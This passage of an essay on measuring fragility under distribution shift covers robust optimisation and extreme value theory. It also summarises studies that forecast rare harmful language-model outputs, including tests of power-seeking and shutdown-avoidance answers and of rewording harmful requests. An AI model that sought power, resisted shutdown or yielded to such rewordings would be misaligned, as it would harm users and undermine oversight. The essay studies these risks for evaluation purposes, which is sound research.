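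Cui and colleagues tested the index on models that predict heart disease, using 918 patient records. They flipped some of the labels in half the records, trained models on that half, and tested them on the other half with correct labels. Models trained to limit fragility had similar accuracy and AUC to ordinary models and generally a lower index. When many training labels were wrong, the version that used optimal transport had the highest AUC. In a simulated clinic that sent uncertain cases to a doctor, one of the low-fragility models had the lowest average cost at almost every combination of costs.

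These results are encouraging for training on faulty labels. But the test patients came from the same dataset as the training patients, so the experiment does not show whether a low index predicts smaller losses when the mix of patients changes.

A second experiment used nine collections of small medical images and introduced no shift. Training a neural network with a penalty on fragility lowered the index on eight collections and raised accuracy on seven, but lowered AUC on eight. In the pneumonia collection, for example, the index improved from 0.134 to 0.128 while AUC fell from 0.956 to 0.934. The network ranked more pairs wrongly even though its index improved, as one would expect if part of the improvement came from lower confidence.

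### An ensemble built to minimise fragility

*Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin, 2026) uses κ to combine eight language models into one classifier. Each model gives a probability for every possible answer, and the ensemble takes a weighted average of these. The loss is the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer. Only the class proportions may shift, so R is the average loss in each class.

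The method repeatedly calculates κ for the current weights, tilts the class proportions towards the classes with the highest losses, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss under those proportions. The weights change little once they are near a point where small adjustments no longer reduce κ.

The table compares the accuracy of this ensemble with that of ensembles whose weights were chosen in three other ways. One minimises average loss, one (Group DRO) minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss, and one (KL-RS) is an earlier form of robust satisficing. SST-5 contains film reviews with five possible ratings, and TREC contains six types of question. In CivilComments, the models detect toxic comments, and the table gives accuracy for the demographic group with the lowest accuracy. In HuffPost, the models classify headlines by topic, with weights set on articles from 2012–2015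 and tested on those from 2016–2018.

| Test | Average loss | Group DRO | KL-RS | New ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5, no shift | 52.9% | 50.0% | 52.8% | 48.0% |
| SST-5, hardest class only | 28.3% | 32.5% | 28.8% | 36.3% |
| TREC, no shift | 78.5% | 77.5% | 78.5% | 77.6% |
| TREC, hardest class only | 67.1% | 69.9% | 66.9% | 72.0% |
| CivilComments, worst group | 56.8% | 57.7% | 56.3% | 59.7% |
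| HuffPost, worst year | 76.8% | 75.6% | 76.7% | 77.2% |

Compared with minimising average loss, the new ensemble loses 4.9 points of accuracy on SST-5 when there is no shift and gains 8.0 points under the most extreme shift. It becomes more accurate only after reviews from the hardest class have replaced somewhere between 31% and 45% of the test set. This trade-off is reasonable if large shifts are likely, but the method cannot show whether they are.

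The film reviews and questions are also favourable tests, because their artificial shifts change only the class proportions, as κ assumes. CivilComments and HuffPost are more informative about real shifts. The ensemble did best on both, even though κ gives no guarantee for changes in demographic groups or in the language of headlines. On HuffPost, it beat minimising average loss by less than a point. Accuracy with the average-loss weights rose from 76.8% in 2016 to 80.3% in 2018, so the later headlines were not harder.

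These gains are hard to attribute to low fragility, because KL-RS also minimises κ but performs almost exactly like the weights that minimise average loss. One difference is that Cetinkaya and colleagues set the KL-RS target 10% above the lowest average loss, but for their own method chose the highest target that the calculation could handle on each dataset. On SST-5, this was 70% of the way from the average loss to the loss of the worst class. Under severe shift, their method overtook Group DRO only when its target was above about 0.75, in a possible range of 0.65 to 0.94. The other methods kept their published settings throughout.

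Some of the robustness came from individual models. GPT-OSS-20B alone scored 48.8% on SST-5 without a shift and 35.2% on the hardest class, close to the ensemble's results. Phi-3.5-mini alone scored 58.6% on its worst group in CivilComments, about one percentage point below the new ensemble but above the other three methods in the table. The ensemble's advantage over the best single model was clearer on TREC, where the ensemble averaged 74.1% across all shifts and the best single model averaged 71.3%.

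In another test, the models had to find a letter hidden among 500 meaningless tokens. The letter was at the end when the researchers set the weights and in the middle during testing. The ensemble beat the average-loss weights by 6.6 points. But the researchers had replaced Gemma-3-12B because it was unusually good at this task, so the result applies to models selected for their weakness at it.

### Choosing a distance, a size and a target

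Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026) recommend choosing the distance according to which errors in the reference distribution would do the most damage, because each distance measures a different kind of spread (*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*). A company worried about rare long delays, for example, should avoid the cap under which the robot with one 12-minute delay looked sturdier. To choose the size of the shift, they find the best decision for each ε and plot its average cost against its sensitivity, so the decision maker can see how much the average cost rises with each reduction in sensitivity. Choosing the size with the lowest average cost on held-out data can instead lead to a size of zero, which gives no protection.

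A related paper by Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, separates two sources of sensitivity in a model with an uncertain parameter, such as average demand, and random outcomes for each value of the parameter. With KL divergence, sensitivity to the parameter depends on how much the average cost varies across the parameter's possible values. Sensitivity to the outcomes depends on how much the cost varies for a given value. More data can eliminate the first kind of sensitivity by revealing the parameter, but usually not the second.

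The same mathematics applies to a population made up of groups if we treat each group as a value of the parameter. B's errors vary only between groups, so its sensitivity is 0.42 to changes between groups and zero to changes within them. A's errors vary only within groups, so its sensitivities are reversed. An analyst who measures only the spread between groups would miss A's weakness to noise.

The choice between fixing a size and fixing a target may matter less than it seems. *From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026) studies a seller who must design a selling mechanism without knowing the exact distribution of customers. It proves that maximising worst-case revenue for a given size of shift and minimising fragility for a given revenue target lead to the same mechanism if the size and the target satisfy a matching condition. Cui and colleagues cite a similar equivalence that holds under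 certain conditions. Where the two approaches are equivalent, the analyst can fix whichever number they can justify.

*Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) replaces the distance between distributions with the error between a forecast and the actual outcome, and limits how much a decision can miss its target as that error grows. This limit applies to the result of each decision, whereas κ covers only averages. The method requires a forecast for each case, and the analyst still has to choose how to score the forecast's errors.

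Analysts who prefer to fix a size can calibrate it on data. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) selects the size by how often the calculated worst-case cost covers the actual cost in validation outcomes. In its synthetic tests, if no initial size gives enough coverage, the method keeps doubling the largest one until the coverage is high enough. This ties ε to observed errors, but a size large enough for the validation outcomes may be too small for a shift they do not contain.

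## Estimating extreme losses from the largest observations

A shift that only reweights the reference data cannot produce a loss above the highest one observed. To estimate losses beyond that point, an analyst can use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The analyst fits a curve to only the largest losses, because a curve that describes ordinary losses well may describe extreme ones badly.

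### The generalized Pareto distribution

The theory began with a theorem about maxima by Fisher and Tippett, which Gnedenko later formalised. *EAGLE* (2026), a paper on detecting industrial defects, states that the observations must be independent and come from the same distribution, which must meet mild regularity conditions. As the number of observations grows, the distribution of their suitably rescaled maximum then approaches a member of a single family, whichever such distribution the observations came from.

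To use this theorem, an analyst can divide the data into blocks, such as weeks, and keep the highest loss in each. *Beyond the Norm* (2025), a survey of synthetic data for rare events, describes a more efficient method, which keeps every loss above a high level u. A week with three very bad losses then contributes all three. Under similar conditions, the amounts by which these losses exceed u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

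share of the losses above u that also exceed u + y ≈ (1 + γy/β)^(−1/γ).

The scale β sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape γ sets how quickly the tail thins. If γ is positive, the tail is a power law with tail exponent α = 1/γ. If γ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/β), an exponential tail. If γ is negative, no loss can exceed u + β/|γ|. The level u is a statistical choice and need not equal the failure threshold K. It must be high enough for the approximation to hold and low enough to leave plenty of losses above it.

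Let q be the share of all losses above u, and let p be a smaller probability. Solving the formula for the loss that is exceeded with probability p gives

u + (β/γ) × [(q/p)^γ − 1],

or u + β × log(q/p) when γ is zero.

### Varying the shape

Suppose 5% of losses exceed u. The table shows how far above u the formula places rarer losses, in multiples of β.

| Loss exceeded once in | Shape 0.1 | Shape 0.2 | Shape 0.3 | Average of the outer two |
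|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cases | 4.8 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 6.1 |
| 10,000 cases | 8.6 | 12.3 | 18.2 | 13.4 |
| 1,000,000 cases | 19.5 | 38.5 | 82.3 | 50.9 |

If the shape is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the estimate for one case in 10,000 rises from 12.3β to 13.4β, even though the average shape is still 0.2. This increase, another result of Jensen's inequality, is larger for rarer cases: 3% for one case in 1,000, 9% for one in 10,000 and 32% for one in a million.

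Averaging the shape estimates of 0.1 and 0.3 understates extreme losses. With the average shape of 0.2, the loss exceeded once in 10,000 cases is 12.3β above u. If the two shapes are instead treated as equally likely, that loss is 14.3β above u, and losses more than 12.3β above u occur about 1.5 times in 10,000 cases.

An uncertainty of 0.1 is realistic. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives the standard error of the estimated shape as (1 + γ)/√n, where n is the number of losses above u. For a shape of 0.2, a standard error of 0.1 takes 144 such losses, or about 2,900 test cases if 5% exceed u. The table slightly exaggerates the effect because it holds β fixed. In fits to real data, higher shape estimates tend to come with lower scale estimates. Allowing for this narrows the range for one case in 10,000 to between 9.3β and 16.7β, with an average of 13.0β.

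Taleb and Douady recommend this kind of test and write that their three-point test works best when the analyst uses a power law and moves its tail exponent up and down. The next table shows why the choice of parameter matters. It gives the loss exceeded once in 10,000 cases, in multiples of the original β above u, and the resulting H. The starting estimate is 12.3.

| What changes | Better case | Worse case | H |
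|---|---|---|---|
| Share of losses above u: 2.5% or 7.5% | 10.1 | 13.8 | −0.4 |
| Scale: 20% lower or higher | 9.9 | 14.8 | 0 |
| Shape: 0.1 or 0.3 | 8.6 | 18.2 | +1.1 |
| All three together | 5.9 | 25.1 | +3.2 |

Extreme losses rise in proportion to the scale, so varying the scale alone gives an H of zero. Varying the share above u gives a slightly negative H. Only varying the shape gives a positive H by itself, and H is much larger when the other two parameters worsen at the same time. H has the same sign whether the analyst varies the shape or the exponent. Changing α from 5 to 4 and to 6 gives estimates of 14.9β and 10.9β, which average 12.9β.

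Two systems can have the same forecast loss but different values of H. Suppose one system has a shape of 0.5 and a scale of 0.29, and another has a shape of −0.2 and a scale of 3.47. Both have a one-in-10,000 loss 12.3 units above u. Moving each shape by 0.1 in both directions gives an H of +1.4 units for the first system and +0.6 for the second. An analyst who reports only the forecast would call them equally risky, although an error about the tail matters more than twice as much for the first.

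### Forecasting rare failures of language models

A language model may pass a test of a thousand queries and still fail in use, where it answers millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the smaller number of queries to the larger. A single response only shows whether the model misbehaved that time, so they measure each query's elicitation probability, the probability that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.0001, which is informative even if the tester never sees a failure.

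The forecast has three steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which has no upper limit.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
3. Extend the line to rarer queries and convert the scores back into probabilities.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one query in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. These probabilities are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so making the query ten times rarer brings the exponent a third closer to zero. Extending the line gives exponents of −2.67 for one query in 10,000 and −1.78 for one in 100,000. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore an elicitation probability of about 1.7%.

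Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most tests, they measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for up to 500,000 queries, and compared these forecasts with those of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The errors in the table are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

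| Quantity | Error, ten highest scores | Error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Fitting only the tail was better on every measure. It also gave false reassurance less often, underestimating the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. But some forecasts were far off. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the truth. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

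The results were similar for less artificial behaviour. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received up to 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) and answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. When no test prompt had raised that probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the average error was 14 points, compared with 18 for forecasts based on the bell curve.

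### The shape that the forecast leaves fixed

Fitting a straight line in the second step assumes that the scores have a shape parameter of exactly zero. Jones and colleagues justify this partly by analogy with training, because searching through more queries is also a kind of optimisation, and a model's loss falls predictably as training uses more computation. They also cite the general theorem on maxima, but that theorem allows positive and negative shape parameters too.

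We can vary the shape in the example above, with the top 1% of queries as the starting level and the scale held fixed.

| Shape of the scores | Forecast for one query in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.3% |
| 0 | 1.7% |
| +0.1 | 9.1% |

The two outer forecasts average 4.7%, almost three times the original forecast. With only ten scores, the standard error of the shape would be about 0.3 (a rough figure for so small a sample), so the data could not rule out either alternative. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that ten observations make the forecasts sensitive to chance, and suggest adding uncertainty estimates and testing the fit of the other shapes. A developer who has already made the forecast can vary the shape without running the model again.

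### More exposure and changed conditions

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which rare failures come to matter. Distribution shift makes them more common, and heavy use makes them almost certain to happen eventually. If one query in 10,000 is dangerous, for example, the chance of meeting at least one is about 10% in a thousand queries and more than 99.99% in a hundred thousand. Extreme value theory is well suited to the effect of heavy use, because the analyst only needs to extrapolate the tail of the same distribution.

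A shift changes the tail itself. Take the system with a shape of 0.2 and 5% of its losses above u. With ten times as many cases, the loss to prepare for is the one exceeded once in 100,000 cases instead of once in 10,000, and the estimate rises from 12.3β to 22.5β. If the number of cases stays the same but a shift doubles the share of losses above u and raises the scale by half, the one-in-10,000 loss rises to 22.4 times the original β, which is nearly the same increase. The analyst could have calculated the effect of the extra cases from the reference data, but those data contain no information about the shift.

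Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They hope past queries will represent future ones for many risks, but note that attackers may adapt and people may use models in new settings. They also suggest updating the forecast with live data. This would make it less vulnerable to shifts, but data reflecting a shift arrive only after it has begun.

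Rewording a harmful request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, even when the rewording isn't meant to trick the model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways. For Phi-4, the worst rewrite of a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

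Angell and colleagues also criticise Jones and colleagues for relying on hand-picked sentences. They instead estimate the probability that a model gives any harmful answer, by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of it and correcting for the difference between the two versions. This takes a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as ordinary testing. Using these estimates for 30% of the rewritten requests, they accurately predicted the worst risks among the other 70%. But they divided the rewrites at random, so nearly every original request had rewrites in both groups. The result therefore supports forecasting risks for more queries of the same kind, but not for new kinds of query.

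Researchers can also sample the tail directly. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, generate prompts at random, keep those with the worst results, and search nearby for worse ones. The probability of a severe result is the product of the shares kept at each stage. For example, keeping the worst tenth three times leads to results with a probability of one in 1,000. They used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers.

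This removes much of the extrapolation, but the estimates still depend on the prompts. They varied substantially with the method of generating the prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the estimates as rates to expect in deployment.

A tester could instead apply a stressor and check whether the shape changes, but this takes a lot of data. Zhou added noise to the inputs of a small language model and scored the toxicity of its answers. With 2,000 prompts, the noise appeared to raise the shape from 0.69 to 0.97, but with 30,000 prompts the two shapes were 0.91 and 0.92. The first comparison used only 100 scores above u in each condition, so the apparent rise of 0.28 was only about one standard error. A standard check of how well the curve fitted the data did not reveal this problem. Detecting a true difference of 0.1 takes at least 1,570 scores above u in each condition, or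 about 31,000 prompts if 5% of scores exceed u.

### Bounded losses and mixed failure types

Like the other tail measures, this method needs a graded loss. Even graded scores cause a problem if they run from 0 to 1, because very bad results pile up just below 1. Zhou's toxicity scores had this problem, and the estimated shapes for the top 5% ranged from 0.91 to 1.21 across four models. A shape of 1 or more implies an infinite average, which is impossible for a score that cannot exceed 1.

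Zhou removed the limit on the scores by converting them to log-odds. After the conversion, the shape parameters for the top 1% of scores were between −0.18 and 0, so the apparently heavy tails were an artefact of the original scale. Jones and colleagues avoid the same problem by converting probabilities into unbounded scores. The analyst should convert the estimates back to the original scale before averaging them.

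A real limit on harm also changes the result of the three-point test. If no loss can exceed u by more than 10β, the estimates for shapes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 become 8.6β, 10β and 10β, and H changes from +1.1β to −0.7β. As with saturated error rates, the negative H is misleading if the limit applies to the score but not to the harm.

The choice of u can also create false findings. On the log-odds scale, two of Zhou's models appeared to have different shapes when u was the 97th percentile, but not when it was the 95th, 96th, 98th or 99th. The analyst should therefore repeat the fit at several values of u and distrust a result that appears at only one.

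Mixed failure types are harder to detect. Suppose a delivery robot's ordinary delays follow the tail with a shape of 0.2, but one trip in 5,000 ends in a breakdown, and half of all breakdowns cause delays of more than 50β above u. The delay exceeded once in 10,000 trips is then about 50β above u, whereas ordinary delays alone would put it at 12.3β. A test of 2,900 trips has a 56% chance of containing no breakdowns, in which case the fitted curve would describe only the ordinary delays. Raising the shape from 0.2 to 0.3 would increase the estimate to 18.2β, still far below 50β.

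If the test does include a breakdown or two, the analyst is fitting one curve to two different processes. Checking the fit may reveal a mismatch, but not its cause. When Zhou scored the same answers by how improbable they were under another language model, the generalized Pareto distribution did not fit any of the models' scores, even though these scores have no upper limit. Sorting the worst cases by cause and fitting each type separately is sensible, but it leaves even fewer observations for each curve and does not account for types that have not yet occurred. Taleb and Douady acknowledge a similar limit in their own test, which can detect the effect of treating a variable as fixed but not the effect of leaving it out of the model.

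## What the measures assume and where they disagree

A system's average loss in use depends on how often each condition occurs and how high the loss is in that condition:

average loss = sum over all conditions of (frequency of the condition) × (loss in that condition).

Nobody knows the future frequencies, but an analyst can measure many of the losses in advance, and some conclusions then hold for any frequencies. Each step up in noise adds more to Classifier A's error rate than the step before, so noise that moves up and down equally often by one step always raises A's average error. The size of the increase still depends on the frequencies. If the noise is one step low 10% of the time and one step high 10% of the time, A's average error rises by 0.8 percentage points. If the noise is one step low half the time and one step high the other half, the increase is 4 points.

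The argument for detecting fragility without the shift distribution has four premises:

1. Shifts do harm through a response that the analyst can measure in advance.
2. The stressors and reweightings that the analyst tries cover the shifts that matter.
3. The response to small or moderate changes indicates the response to larger ones.
4. The system and its response stay the same after the test.

Extrapolation from the largest losses also assumes that conditions keep their present frequencies, so it fits this argument only in part.

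### When the response depends on other users

A test of one system can give the wrong result if many people later use the same system. Kovalenko and Sornette (2012), in *Dynamical Diagnosis and Solutions for Resilient Natural and Social Systems*, describe such a case from finance. A put option is a contract that gains value when an asset's price falls, so it protects the asset's owner in a crash. In the 1980s, large investors began to imitate put options by selling shares automatically as prices fell. By October 1987, more than a third of US institutional investors used this strategy. When the market began to fall, they all sold at once and pushed prices down further. Many scholars later concluded that this made the crash much worse.

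A stress test of a single portfolio would have shown good protection, because one investor's sales hardly affect the price. Delivery robots could have a similar problem. One robot saves time by taking a side street around a traffic jam, but a thousand robots doing the same would block the street.

The analyst can treat the number of users as another stressor and simulate one, a hundred and a thousand robots. This works if the analyst suspects that the robots will affect each other.

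Concept drift is harder to test for, because it changes the right answers. If a hospital adopts new criteria for a diagnosis, a classifier's loss can rise even though its inputs and outputs stay the same. An analyst could relabel the test data under different criteria, but would have to guess what they might be.

### Why the measures disagree about A and B

Choosing what to vary requires a judgement about future shifts. A tester who increases the noise but keeps the same mix of patients will learn nothing about how the system handles a different mix. This is a serious objection to the claim that the methods need no knowledge of the shift.

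The tester needs to know much less than the full shift distribution. For example, an engineer may know that camera lenses get dirty without knowing how quickly. Different causes can also have similar effects. Dirty lenses, dim rooms and ageing sensors all make images harder to read, so a test with noisy images gives some information about all three.

The table shows how the choice of what to vary affects the verdict on classifiers A and B.

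| Measure | What changes | A | B | More fragile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature statistic H | Noise | +4 points | 0 | A |
| Curvature statistic H | Share of B's bad group | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Stability, for a 20% error rate | Mix of inputs | Infinite | 0.044 nats | B |
| Worst-case sensitivity, with KL divergence | Mix of inputs, very slightly | 0 | 0.42 | B |
| Rate κ, with a target of 20% | Mix of inputs, by any amount | 0 | 0.66 per nat | B |
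| Extrapolation from the largest losses | Number of cases | No result | No result | No verdict |

Extrapolation gives no result because every error has the same loss. Stability based on optimal transport lets inputs change, and it agrees with the noise test if A's images are closer to an error than B's are, as in the earlier example.

The noise test and the reweighting measures are both right, because they measure the effects of different shifts. The noise test changes the error rate within each group and keeps the group shares fixed, while the reweighting measures do the reverse. A's errors are spread evenly across the groups, so only noise affects it. B is affected by both, but much more by reweighting.

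Both changes can also happen at once. One more step of noise raises B's error rate from 10% to 12%. B already misclassifies its entire bad group, so the extra errors must come from the other 90% of images, of which it now misclassifies 2.2%. If the bad group also doubles to 20% of the inputs, B's error rate rises to 21.8% (20% + 0.8 × 2.2%), compared with 19% for A.

At the usual noise level, B is worse than A once the bad group exceeds 10% of the inputs. With one more step of noise, that threshold rises to 17%. To choose between them, a clinic has to judge whether the group is likely to grow that much, but it doesn't need a probability for every possible shift.

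### Kovalenko and Sornette's criticism of antifragility

Kovalenko and Sornette argue that the systems Taleb calls antifragile are designed to profit from particular stressors and remain vulnerable to others. From this they conclude that antifragility does not exist and that the concept is misleading.

Their main example is the put option. Besides the crash of 1987, they discuss similar contracts that the insurer AIG sold to banks before the 2008 financial crisis. These contracts would pay out if mortgage securities lost value, so the banks seemed to gain from a housing crash. But the banks were still exposed to the failure of AIG, which had sold so many contracts that it could not pay when the crash came and needed a rescue by the Federal Reserve and later the US Treasury.

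A test that varied only the value of the securities could easily have missed this. Suppose a contract pays €1 million for each percentage point a security falls, and the seller goes bankrupt if the fall exceeds 20 points. Tests with falls of 10 and 20 points would show payouts of €10 million and €20 million, but after a fall of 21 points the buyer might get nothing.

Taleb's letter to *Nature* helps to answer part of this objection, although it replies to a different critic, Michael Shermer, who had reviewed his book. In the letter, Taleb defines fragility as accelerating sensitivity to a harmful stressor, and antifragility as the opposite. By this definition, a contract can be antifragile to house prices and fragile to the finances of its seller. In a piece for Edge, a website of essays on science, Taleb instead calls anything antifragile that benefits from variability on average, without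 naming a source of variability. The AIG case is strong evidence against this broader definition.

Kovalenko and Sornette accept that a strategy can benefit, on average, from variability in a particular stressor, so their examples don't rule out antifragility. The examples show that calling a system antifragile is misleading unless the speaker names the stressor and the range over which the system benefits.

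Their other objection is that antifragile systems often achieve less than fragile ones. Taleb contrasts hunter-gatherers with modern cities and artisans with industry, but farming supports far more people than hunting, and factories produce far more than artisans. They argue that, at the extreme, a beggar is antifragile because he has nothing to lose. This objection does not affect the mathematics of curvature, but it is a good reason not to treat antifragility as a goal in itself, since a useful classifier that is somewhat fragile can be better than one so inaccurate that it cannot get worse.

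### How much harm a small shift can do

Just as no system benefits from every stressor, almost every system has some shift that harms it. The lemma in *The Relativity of AGI* that establishes this moves a share η of the probability onto one case on which the system fails. If the original failure rate was p, the new rate is

(1 − η) × p + η = p + η × (1 − p).

The failure rate rises by η × (1 − p), which is never more than η, so moving 1% of cases can add at most one percentage point.

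This limit applies to every shift of the same size, if we measure size by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one set of cases. The failures are one such set, so the probability of failure cannot change by more than this distance. The lemma therefore shows that a small shift can do harm, but not that the harm is disproportionate to the shift.

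The paper concludes that arbitrarily small shifts can make a system fail at least one of the paper's requirements for artificial general intelligence, but its theorem covers only shifts larger than the failure rate that the requirement allows. Suppose a system fails on 1% of tasks and the limit is 10%. Moving 1% of the probability to a failing task raises the failure rate to only 1.99%. To exceed the limit, a shift must move more than 9.1% of the probability to failing tasks. Only a system that is already at its limit can fail the requirement after an arbitrarily small shift.

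A small shift can still do disproportionate harm if some failures are very severe, because the limit applies only to the number of failures. The delivery robot from earlier is 3 minutes late on average. If 1% of its trips become breakdowns with a 500-minute delay, the average rises to 8 minutes.

A shift can also be small by one measure and large by another. One more step of noise seems modest, but it changes every image, so the total variation distance may be close to 100%. The lemma then allows almost any rise in the failure rate, including A's jump from 10% to 19%.

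### A failing group missing from the data

Suppose a version of A also misclassifies every image from a group that makes up 0.3% of the inputs. A random sample of n images misses a group with share ε with probability (1 − ε)^n, so a sample of 1,000 images has a 5% chance of missing this group. If it does, the analyst would estimate a 10% risk everywhere and an infinite stability at a 20% error rate. The true stability is 0.30 nats, because the error rate reaches 20% when the group grows to 11% of the inputs.

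The three-point test would also miss the group, because it uses the same images at every noise level. Extrapolating from the largest losses would describe only the failures in the sample.

A larger sample helps if a group is rare but not if it is absent from the reference distribution. Any shift that introduces an absent group has infinite KL divergence, so stability excludes such shifts by definition, and even its exact value would not reveal fragility to them.

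But the analyst can work out how large an unknown group would have to become to cause a given amount of harm. If the known inputs have an error rate of p and the system fails on the entire new group, the overall error rate reaches y when the group's share is

(y − p) / (1 − p).

If a system's error rate is 10%, a new type of patient can't push it to 20% while making up less than 11% of a clinic's patients, provided nothing else changes. Calculating this limit requires no data on the new patients. But the limit is the same for every system with a 10% error rate, so it can't show which of those systems are more fragile.

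A tester can also add unusual cases by hand, such as images from another type of scanner. This extends the test to groups that someone has thought of.

### An opponent who picks the shift

An opponent does not have to keep the shift small, so stability and worst-case sensitivity may suit this case less well than they seem to, even though both are based on the most damaging shift of a given size. An opponent can raise B's error rate to 100% by sending it only images from its bad group. This shift is 2.3 nats, about fifty times B's stability at a 20% error rate, but it may take very little effort. A random search finds a misclassified image after ten attempts on average, and the opponent can then look for more like it.

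A's infinite stability at that error rate assumes that the opponent can choose a type of image but not the exact image. If A always gives the same answer to the same file, an opponent can find one misclassified file, again after ten attempts on average, and keep sending it. A's error rate then rises to 100% as well.

For this opponent, the analyst should use the loss on each file instead of the conditional risk. Using the loss on each file was misleading earlier because it made A and B look the same, but here they are equally vulnerable.

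The three-point test also suits accidental changes better than deliberate ones. H compares the harm from more noise with the benefit from less, but an opponent will only add noise. The loss at the highest noise level the opponent can reach is therefore more informative than H. For example, H is zero for a system whose loss rises steeply but linearly with noise, even though an opponent can do a lot of damage to it.

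It would be better to measure how many attempts a successful attack takes. If a random attempt succeeds with probability p, the opponent needs 1/p attempts on average, or ten at 10% and a million at one in a million. The elicitation probabilities that Jones and colleagues estimate could be used this way. An opponent who learns from failed attempts will usually need fewer, so 1/p can greatly overstate the protection.

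### A cliff beyond the largest step

The methods are also unreliable if a system's response changes suddenly outside the tested range. Suppose classifier D has a 10% error rate at every noise level up to two steps above normal and a 50% error rate three steps above normal. H is zero with a step of one or two, but +20 points with a step of three. The reweighting measures and the extrapolation of extreme losses also miss this increase if all the reference images have the usual noise level.

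Language models can have cliffs like this. In Eliav's experiment with long documents, recall was almost flat up to 64,000 tokens but fell sharply at greater lengths, so a tester who stopped at 64,000 would have missed the drop.

Taleb (2012), in *How To Detect, Measure and Talk About (Anti)Fragility*, says only that harm to fragile things increases with the intensity of a shock up to a certain level. This does not help a tester decide whether to try a larger shock after finding no increase in harm.

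With varied reference data, the reweighting measures can detect a cliff that the three-point test misses because its steps are too small. Suppose 0.5% of D's reference images are three steps noisier than normal, and the analyst includes noise among the variables that can shift. D's error rate reaches 20% when the share of these images grows to 25%, so its stability is 0.77 nats.

The tester can also get a warning while the error rate is still flat by measuring the classifier's margin. This is the probability the classifier gives to the right answer minus the highest probability it gives to any other answer. An image is misclassified when its margin is negative. Suppose D's median margin is 0.6 at the usual noise level, 0.5 one step higher and 0.3 two steps higher. The margin has fallen by 0.1 and then by 0.2. If it falls by 0.3 at the next step, the median margin reaches zero and about half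 the images are misclassified.

This forecast assumes that the margin keeps falling in the same pattern. Some failures happen without the margin falling first. An agent that depends on an online service may work perfectly until the service shuts down, and a tester can only discover the danger by switching the service off.

### Testing again after the system changes

Even a thorough test can become outdated. In *Position*, Jin and Lee argue that developers should keep testing systems after release, because conditions change, a system's model of the world is always incomplete, and systems that face no new challenges can lose the ability to handle them. They recommend controlled exposure to rare events, monitoring for new attacks, and regular stress tests run in simulations or on a small scale to limit the danger.

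Their mathematical argument uses payoffs, so higher values are better. It compares the real value of the best possible plan with the real value of the plan that the system believes is best. They call the difference the robustness gap. Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut or the main road:

| Route | Value in the robot's model | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 50 | 38 |
| Main road | 48 | 47 |

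The robot chooses the shortcut, and the robustness gap is 47 − 38, or 9. Jin and Lee show that the gap is at least the error about the chosen plan (12), minus the plan's apparent advantage (2) and the error about the best plan (1), which is also 9. This result holds only if the robot overrates the shortcut, although their formal condition restricts only the size of the error. A robot that underrated its chosen plan by 12 might still have chosen the best one.

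The theorem Jin and Lee rely on shows that, for any environment with at least three states and two steps, someone can construct a mistaken model that leads to a very bad plan. They conclude that catastrophic failures are inevitable in complex systems, but the theorem does not show that every system has such a model.

The argument for repeated testing does not require failure to be inevitable, because risk accumulates over time. An event with a 10% chance of happening each year has a 65% chance of happening within ten years and a 96% chance within thirty. A risk that seems acceptable for a short trial may therefore be unacceptable for a system in use for decades.

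They also consider the objection that regular updates and incremental tests are already enough. They reply that new weaknesses can appear faster than developers can fix them, and that new prompts for getting around a language model's safeguards often appear within days of an update. The same problem limits their own proposal, because frequent tests shorten the delay in detecting a harmful change but cannot remove it. If a developer tests a system every three months, a harmful change that happens at a random time will go undetected for about six weeks on average, even if the test always detects it.

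Testing again is also necessary for any claim that a system has improved because of stress. Flowerday, Papa and Flowerday (2026), in *Beyond Resilience*, propose two requirements for calling a system antifragile, in work on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. First, the system's payoff must be a convex function of stress, as in Taleb's definition. Second, after the system has adapted, it must perform better than before under comparable stress:

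post-disruption gain = performance after adaptation − performance before adaptation.

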